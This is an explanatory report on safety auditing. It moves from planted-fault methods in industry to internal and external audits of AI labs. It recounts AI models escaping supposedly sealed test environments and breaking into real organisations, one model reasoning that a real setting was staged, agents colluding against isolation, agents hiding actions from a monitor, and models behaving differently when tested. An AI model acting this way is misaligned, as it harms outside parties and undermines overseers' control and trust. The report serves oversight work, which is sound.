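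A companion paper, *Process evaluation of the effects of patient safety auditing in hospital care* (Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues, 2018), suggests a simpler reason for the disappointing result. After fifteen months, the departments had fully carried out only 17 of their 81 planned improvements. Those they finished were mostly tasks such as managing medical devices and writing protocols, while the unfinished ones included recruiting staff and reorganising care that involved several specialties. Because so few improvements were complete, the result is very little evidence of how many dangers the auditors had found or missed.

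### Testing the audit itself

A company can directly estimate how likely its auditors are to find a defect by planting some. Someone outside the audit team prepares, say, 20 known faults and counts how many the auditors report. Nobody should disable a working control to create a fault. The planted faults could be a false entry in a copy of the valve register, a wrong serial number on a spare valve in the storeroom, or a real fault that the site has already made safe but not yet repaired. The organiser keeps a list and removes every fault afterwards.

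If the auditors find 12 of the 20 planted faults, the best estimate of their detection probability is 60%, though with so few faults the true figure could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. A second team can look for the same faults without seeing the first team's results. If it finds only one of the eight that the first team missed, the two teams probably tend to miss the same kinds of fault. This method is limited because people can plant only the kinds of defect they have thought of. If the planted faults are mostly wrong labels, a high score doesn't show whether the auditors would find undersized valves.

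A company can also estimate an audit's detection probability without planting faults, by having a second team repeat the audit blind. Suppose team A finds 12 faults, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team A found six of team B's ten, which suggests a detection probability of 60%. If team A's 12 faults are 60% of the total, there are about 20 faults. The teams found 16 different ones, so about four remain. This works only if the teams' errors are independent. If there were another 20 faults that neither team knew how to recognise, the two lists would be the same, but team A's real detection probability would be 30%. The estimated detection probability is therefore likely to be too high when the teams are similar.

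The third method is to compare past audits with faults discovered later. Whenever a serious fault comes to light, someone checks whether it existed at the last audit and whether the auditors reported it. Counting only faults that caused accidents would make auditors seem worse than they are, because it would leave out faults that they found and managers repaired. The company should count those too, along with faults revealed by routine tests and near misses. If auditors reported six serious faults over five years and missed eight that emerged later, they caught six out of 14, or 43%. The true figure is probably lower, since some faults will still be hidden.

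Each method has its own bias, so a company should use more than one if it can. Planting defects is the quickest. Comparing audits with later discoveries takes years but covers faults nobody thought to plant.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

Most companies have never tested their auditors, so a board that does this calculation today has to guess the detection probability. It also has to guess how likely a defect was before the audit. Bloomfield and Littlewood acknowledge a similar weakness in their own field. They write that models of how backup systems fail together have mainly improved engineers' understanding, and that it is still very hard to estimate the numbers for a particular system.

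Rough numbers can still show which assumption matters most. The table gives the chance that a plant has a defect despite one clean audit, again assuming that 90% of sound plants get a clean report.

| Detection probability | 10% chance before the audit | 20% chance before | 30% chance before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.5% | 19% | 29% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

If an audit has a 15% chance of detecting a defect, a clean result barely changes the board's view, whatever the board believed beforehand. If it has a 60% chance, a clean result cuts the probability of a defect roughly in half in every column. The rate of false alarms hardly matters. The 10% in the middle of the table would become 11% if auditors gave a clean report to 80% of sound plants, and 9% if they gave one to all of them. So two directors who disagree about how dangerous the plant was can still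 agree that nearly all the reassurance comes from the detection probability, and that the company should spend money on testing that probability.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safety cases for advanced AI systems. It recommends that developers prioritize doubts partly by how much each could reduce confidence in the main claim, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve.

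A manager who wants a reassuring answer can misuse the calculation by choosing a high detection probability, and the board may mistake a figure of 10% in its papers for a measurement. The board can guard against this by asking the auditors to write down, before they visit, which serious defects they expect to be able to find and why. It should also ask for a range for each detection probability. If the auditors can't rule out a probability of 15%, the board should plan as though it had learned almost nothing about that defect from the audit.

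## Internal safety audits at AI labs

The board of an AI lab, like the board of a chemical company, needs to know whether its auditors would have reported a serious problem if one had existed. An AI lab's hazards are harder to see than a vessel of flammable gas. Engineers may need only an afternoon to change the software that confines a model, and they are often still finding out what the model can do. But AI labs also have critical controls, and most of these leave traces that an auditor can check.

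### What an auditor would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what an audit can cover into three levels. Model-level audits cover what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. System-level audits cover the arrangements around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who makes the decisions and what information they have.

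Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Findings about governance last longest, but they can diverge from the actual state of the technology. In 2017, for example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, yet intruders exploited known software flaws that it had left unrepaired. An auditor therefore needs evidence from more than one level.

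An internal audit can check whether the company followed its safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. The auditor can pick several past releases and check that the required tests took place on time. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the digital fingerprint of the model that testers examined with that of the model customers received. They also suggest looking for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety objections, and for cases where the framework stopped or changed a decision.

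Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reviewed its own compliance in this way. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that a review in October 2024 found one round of tests finished three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make it look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff wouldn't rush. The longer interval may have been sensible, but an independent auditor would have asked whether six months was short enough, given how fast the models were improving.

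Internal audits also cover the isolation of test environments, the closed-off computers on which staff test what a model can do. Isolation matters most in tests of hacking ability, because staff instruct the model to break into computer systems.

The auditor should also find out how much model activity the lab monitors. A lab may watch its customers' use closely but hardly monitor its own researchers' use of unreleased models. She needs a count of all activity from a source other than the monitoring system. Suppose the billing records for the lab's computers show 50,000 runs in a week in which a model worked with real tools, but the monitoring system has records of only 41,000. Then 18% of the runs went unmonitored, even if the monitoring team truthfully reports that it checked everything it received.

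Access to model weights is a more familiar security problem. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, detailed logging and approval by more than one person among its protections. In 2024 Anthropic also planned to grant access only temporarily and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder. An auditor can list every account that can read the weights, including software accounts, and check whether each was approved. With a senior manager's permission, she could open fake weights from an ordinary researcher's account and time how long security staff take to call.

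The last subject is how the lab handles incidents. OpenAI's framework describes a response plan that covers reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. The incident register includes only events that somebody recognised as incidents, so an auditor can also sample user complaints and engineers' fault reports to check whether any belonged in it. Gomez and colleagues also give a hypothetical finding that would be easy to overlook, in which routine deletion removes the relevant conversations before investigators can read them.

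### Are the test environments really sealed?

Suppose an AI lab has 600 test environments that it describes as sealed off from the internet. Its own staff built 480 of them, and a contractor runs the other 120. An auditor wants to know whether a program inside one of them can reach anything outside it.

The auditor takes her list of test environments from the records of computers that ran tests last quarter, because the safety team's register might omit a forgotten environment. She draws 30 environments at random from each of the two groups. All 60 have a settings file meant to block outgoing connections. For 41 of them, she also finds a record that somebody checked the block before the latest test.

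An engineer then runs a short script inside each environment, with no AI model present. The script tries to contact only a server that belongs to the audit team, so the test can't harm anyone. It tries a direct connection, then a lookup of a web address, then the service programmers use to download software packages.

All 30 of the lab's own environments block every attempt. In three of the contractor's, the script gets out through the package service, which runs on a separate machine with its own internet connection. The settings files were correct, but they didn't cover that machine.

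The best estimate is that 12 of the contractor's 120 environments are open, though the number could plausibly be from 3 to about 30. The auditor found none open among the lab's own environments, but with only 30 checks she can't rule out at 95% confidence that more than 40 of the 480 are open. Engineers usually copy environments from a template, so faults are likely to cluster. If all three open environments came from one template, she should test every other copy of it. She should also read the network logs to find out whether a model has already used the opening.

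Blocking the three connections wouldn't be enough to close the finding, because 19 of the 60 environments had no record of a check before use. The lab could run the script automatically whenever an environment starts, and refuse to load a model if the script reaches anything outside the environment. The auditor could later test that control by planting an open environment, again without a model in it, and checking whether the lab's software stops it.

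### The case for an internal audit function

The proposal that AI labs should have permanent staff for this work comes largely from *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts with the board, where most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. An internal audit team, the third line in the three lines model, would report directly to the board. If the executive in charge of risk reports that a model is safe to release, the head of audit could tell the directors whether the method behind that conclusion is sound.

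Schuett expects three benefits, and the main one is that auditors could find ineffective safety practices. He gives several reasons why a lab's tests of its models might mislead it. The lab may never have tested for some dangerous capability, and test results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Most tests also show only what a model does, not why. Safety frameworks create a similar incentive. At the time, the leading labs had promised to pause if their safeguards were inadequate, and because a pause would be extremely expensive, everyone involved had a reason to find them adequate.

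The second benefit is a better-informed board. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. They reportedly felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett doesn't claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome. The third benefit is that employees could take safety concerns to someone who doesn't answer to their manager, though Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for auditors.

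Schuett also sets out three limits. First, auditors slow work and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months to that. Second, senior managers can gain informal influence over formally independent auditors, so he also wants outside checks. Third, the benefits depend on who the auditors are, and few people know both AI and auditing.

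Schuett thinks these limits don't outweigh the benefits, and calls an audit function an "obvious first step". His evidence comes from other kinds of company, where studies have linked internal audit to stronger financial controls and less fraud. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and fraud is much more common than catastrophe, so these studies don't show that auditors would prevent a disaster at an AI lab. His argument about who tells the board what is stronger, and doesn't depend on those studies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends much the same arrangement for a government-led project to build very advanced AI, possibly under an inspector general like those in American federal agencies.

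Schuett did not specify how an internal audit team would work day to day. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive material, such as model weights, could stay with the lab's own auditors, or outsiders could examine it in a secure room where they can't copy anything.

Timing audits is harder. Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. Even the rapid reviews they describe take six to eight weeks, or 40 to 50% of that interval. An internal audit team that examined each new model from scratch would therefore spend much of its time on models about to be replaced. It would do better to test standing controls, such as network isolation and limits on access to model weights, and keep some staff free for a quick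 review after an incident.

### What safety frameworks promised in 2025

Few companies had publicly promised anything like this by December 2025, when SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published an assessment of 12 safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% that it partly addresses it, 50% that it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that it could hardly be better. One researcher gave the initial scores for governance, including audit, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

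| Company | Score for internal audit | What its framework offered |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | Independent internal audit, but possibly only of procedures |
| G42 | 25% | Independent internal audits of compliance, but not of whether controls work |
| Anthropic | 25% | Some independent validation and internal compliance reviews, but no named audit function |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Governance reviews, without saying who does them or what they cover |
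| xAI | 10% | Regular reviews of its own compliance, without an independent auditor |
| OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% | Nothing |

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Amazon's zero means that its framework gives auditors no part in AI safety. The company may still have auditors, since it is large and has established corporate governance. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the document that normally contains them.

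The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company. Still, a lack of known methods is unlikely to explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues found that companies did much worse on governance than they could have by adopting their competitors' best practices, and internal audit is an old profession with detailed standards.

### Arrangements at three labs in 2026

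Anthropic has since replaced the framework that SaferAI scored. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause regardless of what competitors do. It relies more on published safety goals and on Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has released. This makes an auditor's job harder, because judging whether a risk estimate is sound takes much more expertise than checking whether a company paused when its rules required it to.

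The same policy has strengthened some checks on management. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. It must also receive regular briefings. Employees have more ways to report suspected breaches of the policy and can now make informal inquiries first. The policy continues to change, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies, has recorded a version dated 14 August 2026. An auditor would have to judge each decision by the version in force when it was made.

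At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does much of the internal scrutiny. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a group of the company's own leaders from different departments. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises senior management on whether the model is safe enough to release. Stelling and colleagues point out that management may also decide without the group. OpenAI (2025) explained before an AI summit in Paris that a board committee above the group can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

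In the three lines model, the Safety Advisory Group looks like a second line. Its members challenge and advise, but they read reports that other employees have written, and some may run departments that want the release. An internal auditor would check whether those reports were true. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework gives much more detail about incidents and security, so auditors would at least have clearer criteria than before.

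Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer about its arrangements when SaferAI assessed it. It referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 12% for risk governance overall, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. The score reflects disclosure, so Google may still have capable auditors examining its AI work, but outsiders cannot rely on them without knowing who they are and what they check.

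The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more than most of these frameworks had promised. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Gomez and colleagues summarise its eighth commitment as requiring each signatory to make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages the most serious risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company may use its own auditors, outsiders or both. A lab could therefore technically comply by having a manager assess a colleague's department. The board can prevent this by asking who holds each power over the audit, from setting its scope to closing its findings.

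### How long two problems went unnoticed

Two disclosures in 2026 give some idea of how quickly labs notice a serious problem. Neither came from a formal audit, so they can't show how well internal auditors would have done, but they show what the existing checks missed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company's models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. In six test runs, models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real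 data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its past tests, finds signs of internet access and stops all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
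| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

Anthropic didn't notice the earliest incidents for at least twelve weeks, although the evidence was in its records. Once it looked, it found all three within about a day. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic started the review only after a competitor's accident, and without that the delay might have been much longer.

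Anthropic names several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Staff could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the tests, or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Testing the routes would probably have taken the least work. A script like the one at the invented lab could have found the open connection before any model used it. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a break-in, so an auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000.

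Anthropic promised to monitor test records continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also mentions a temporary halt in training, tighter security and organisational changes. Because these are promises and early steps, an auditor would want to return in a few months and test the environments, including the contractor's.

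In the second case, OpenAI learned in August of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal. An auditor would want to know whether the lab's monitoring recorded the activity when it happened. If it did, the lab needs people or software to read the records sooner, and if it didn't, the lab needs to monitor more of what its models do.

Two cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, and they include only problems that eventually came to light. But a delay of weeks or months matters more for an AI model than for a rusting pipe, because the model can run thousands of times a day in the meantime.

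### Where the comparison with industry holds

Anthropic's incidents closely resemble one at the Buncefield fuel depot, where a contractor's staff misunderstood what a padlock was for and left a safety switch in a state where it could fail. In both cases, two organisations understood a critical control differently, and neither tested it in the state they used it in. Auditors in either industry can look for such misunderstandings by asking each organisation separately what the other is responsible for.

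A test environment that safely contained one model may not contain a more capable successor, even if nobody has changed a setting, just as the relief valve in the hypothetical chemical plant became too small when managers raised throughput. Auditors should therefore treat a new model as a change to every control that has to contain it.

The advice on independence and follow-up also applies to AI labs, since it concerns people rather than machinery. AI labs are easier to audit than refineries in one respect, because computers record nearly everything they do. If the lab has kept the logs and nobody could alter them, an auditor can often review all of the past year's computer activity, including overnight, without having been there.

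### Where it fails

The lack of settled standards is a more serious difference. An auditor at a refinery can compare a relief valve with engineering rules that the refinery didn't write. AI labs largely write their own criteria and can change them. Schuett warned that methods for auditing the most advanced AI didn't exist yet and might soon become outdated once developed. In SaferAI's assessment, all 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, along with most of its levels for loss of control over a model. An auditor can verify that a lab followed such rules but can't yet say with much authority that following them makes the model safe.

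Labs would be mistaken to wait for standards to mature before auditing controls such as network isolation and access to weights, because ordinary computer security already offers good criteria for these. For other controls, auditors can report separately on whether the lab followed its rules and whether the rules seem adequate, and say how confident they are in each finding.

Unlike a relief valve, a model can also behave differently when it is tested. If it recognises the test, it might hide an ability or follow rules that it would otherwise break. Restaurants in Las Vegas did something similar when they heard that an inspector was in the building, but a model could in principle do it in every test. OpenAI's framework treats the result of a single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a clean result means only that the test didn't bring out a dangerous ability on that occasion.

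Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite mistake, in which models took real systems for part of a test. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the scene was staged, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. The package ended up on 15 real systems. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

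How a model interprets its situation can therefore change its behavior, so auditors can't rely on formal tests alone. They can compare test results with records of the model's ordinary work, as the auditor at the chemical plant compared permits with the gate log. The comparison helps less if the model can't distinguish tests from ordinary work, or if it has information that someone will read the records of its ordinary work too.

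The final difference is that AI systems can do some of the auditing. Labs will probably need this help, because a person who spent ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would need about 23,500 hours, or roughly thirteen working years. Schuett expects AI to make auditors more capable. Gomez and colleagues see continuous automated auditing as a useful addition to periodic audits, provided that people oversee the software.

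Even a good AI auditor leaves people with a lot to read. Suppose it flags every break-in and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 141,006 runs, including six with break-ins, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms, and a tired reviewer might dismiss the six real alarms too.

A worse problem is that when a lab uses one of its models to check another, both may have learned the same mistaken assumptions from similar training. An AI auditor that also took the date 2026 as proof of a simulation might have read Mythos 5's reasoning and found nothing wrong. The lab can test for this by planting records of known break-ins, much as a company can plant faults for human auditors. It should also have people, or a model from another company, read a random sample of the runs that the AI auditor cleared, because the auditor's alarms don't show what it missed.

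## External audits of AI labs

Outsiders usually have to take an AI lab's word for what its internal auditors found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify labs' claims about safety and security and compare labs' practices with relevant standards. These auditors would need secure access to information that the labs keep private.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain work if labs adopted the proposal, but they also know better than most what such an audit involves.

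### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: people deliberately misusing a model, a model behaving in unintended ways, thieves or saboteurs gaining access to the lab's systems, and harms from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out broader effects on society, such as people losing skills from relying on AI.

They also want auditors to judge the whole company rather than one model, because an accurate finding about one part may not hold for the company as a whole. A lab's public model might have strong safeguards while its researchers use an unreleased one with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Someone might relax a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and safeguards on a public service don't stop a thief from copying the model's weights from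 a poorly guarded server.

Auditors would examine a lab's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would check the hardware partly because its use can reveal activities that the lab didn't mention. If the projects the lab has declared account for only 70% of the computing power it used last quarter, the auditors should ask what the other 30% was used for.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

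The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much a conclusion relies on the auditor's own evidence rather than the company's word.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What readers must take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including that staff do what the documents say | $300,000–600,000 |
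| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
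| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the hypothetical lab with 600 sealed test environments would run her own tests on one model and read the lab's statement that the environments are sealed. She might find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or a policy that plainly contradicts the lab's other documents, but she wouldn't learn whether the seals work.

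At AAL-2, an auditor could try to connect to the internet from a sample of the environments. She could also repeat some of the lab's own model tests and check that the model she examined is the one customers use. She would probably notice careless work, but she could miss an environment with internet access outside her sample, or deliberate deception by the lab.

At AAL-3, an auditor could examine any environment of their choice, and software would alert them when someone changed a setting. Records of computing power should reveal any large hidden training run, provided the records are genuine. At AAL-4, several teams would also check the hardware and the monitoring software for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

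They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all the most capable AI systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if people invested heavily and soon.

They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the estimates may be too low. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in August 2026, it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, enough to pay for an entire AAL-1 audit by their estimate.

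An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a lab's safeguards are poor, so a level doesn't measure how safe a lab is. It also doesn't give the probability that the audit would detect a problem. The descriptions of what each level can detect are expert judgement, and a lab could test them by planting harmless faults and checking whether auditors find them.

### Does a higher level mean a more independent auditor?

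The requirements for independence become stricter at higher levels, but unevenly. For financial independence, auditors at AAL-1 only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they must not depend too heavily on one client, and people who move between labs and audit firms must wait before working on each other's audits. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

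Brundage and colleagues note that financial audit firms commonly limit any one client to 10% or 15% of their annual fees. AI auditors might need a higher limit because there are so few leading AI companies. Many AI experts also own shares in the labs, so banning all shareholders could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose that the lead auditor hold no direct stake and that other team members disclose theirs.

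The auditor's power over scope and access grows most from level to level. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything. Under the proposal, auditors would draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The company can correct factual errors in the draft report, but the auditor would record the company's objections and how they were handled. The company's board and executives would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also get the full report.

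The main weakness is in how auditors are appointed. The level descriptions specify independently selected teams only at AAL-4, so a lab could provide all the access required at AAL-3 to auditors it had picked for their leniency. The proposal tries to limit this with standard contracts and a body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. The level descriptions also don't specify who confirms that the lab has fixed a problem. Readers of an AI audit therefore need to know who chose the auditor and who confirmed the fixes, as well as which level the audit reached.

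### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do and how they might cause catastrophes, has done much of the outside reviewing so far. It used to be wary of the word "audit". In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described its early work with the models as informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement.

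METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the argument. In October 2025, METR published a review of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for it. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

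In its next review, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed two versions, one dated 11 February and one received on 3 March, and published an explanation of how its two reviews differed. It said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, and promised a new review if any further change affected its opinion. Readers could therefore see which text the reviewers had approved.

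METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report covering AI systems that automate AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and its wording, and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

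That review still depended on what Anthropic chose to collect and share. The risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public version. Reviewers working from a company's report can more easily find a weak argument in it than a danger it never mentions.

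For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could use in the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is releasing a model.

### The Hugging Face investigation

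In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, models that act on their own with software tools, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 28 July METR, an AI safety organisation, published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' findings and the conditions they worked under. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

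OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or whether its planned repairs would work. Agents had used similar message boards since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both periods were out of scope.

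The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then gave them 1,196 records from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. To check the new set, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

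The auditors interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

Many of the records were also too long for a person to read. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, someone would need nearly four weeks to read a record of three million tokens, the word fragments that models process. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the agents doing the reading in a lie, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

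OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though it had agreed that the investigators could describe their scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they considered whether other companies would invite investigators in future when making some choices. METR took no payment, so this pressure came from its need for access.

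Readers of the report on LessWrong, an online forum, objected to these terms. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for the access and editorial freedom that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, by law if necessary. Such access would have let the investigators follow the agents past 13 July. But an inquiry with legal powers would probably have taken much longer, whereas this report was published six weeks after the attack.

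Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents, and they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, which OpenAI could redact, and the researchers had no right to reveal what it removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has verified this.

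### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

The labs and the evaluators then argued about what reviewers could publish. Both companies had wanted significant control over this to protect their trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic became more open during the talks, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

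Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing the redacted material. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

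OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
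| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material on technical, security or commercial grounds, and picks which staff to make available | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

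METR will also do two assessments at OpenAI, one of a model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) and one of monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings too. Goodfire's role sounds more like technical help than an audit.

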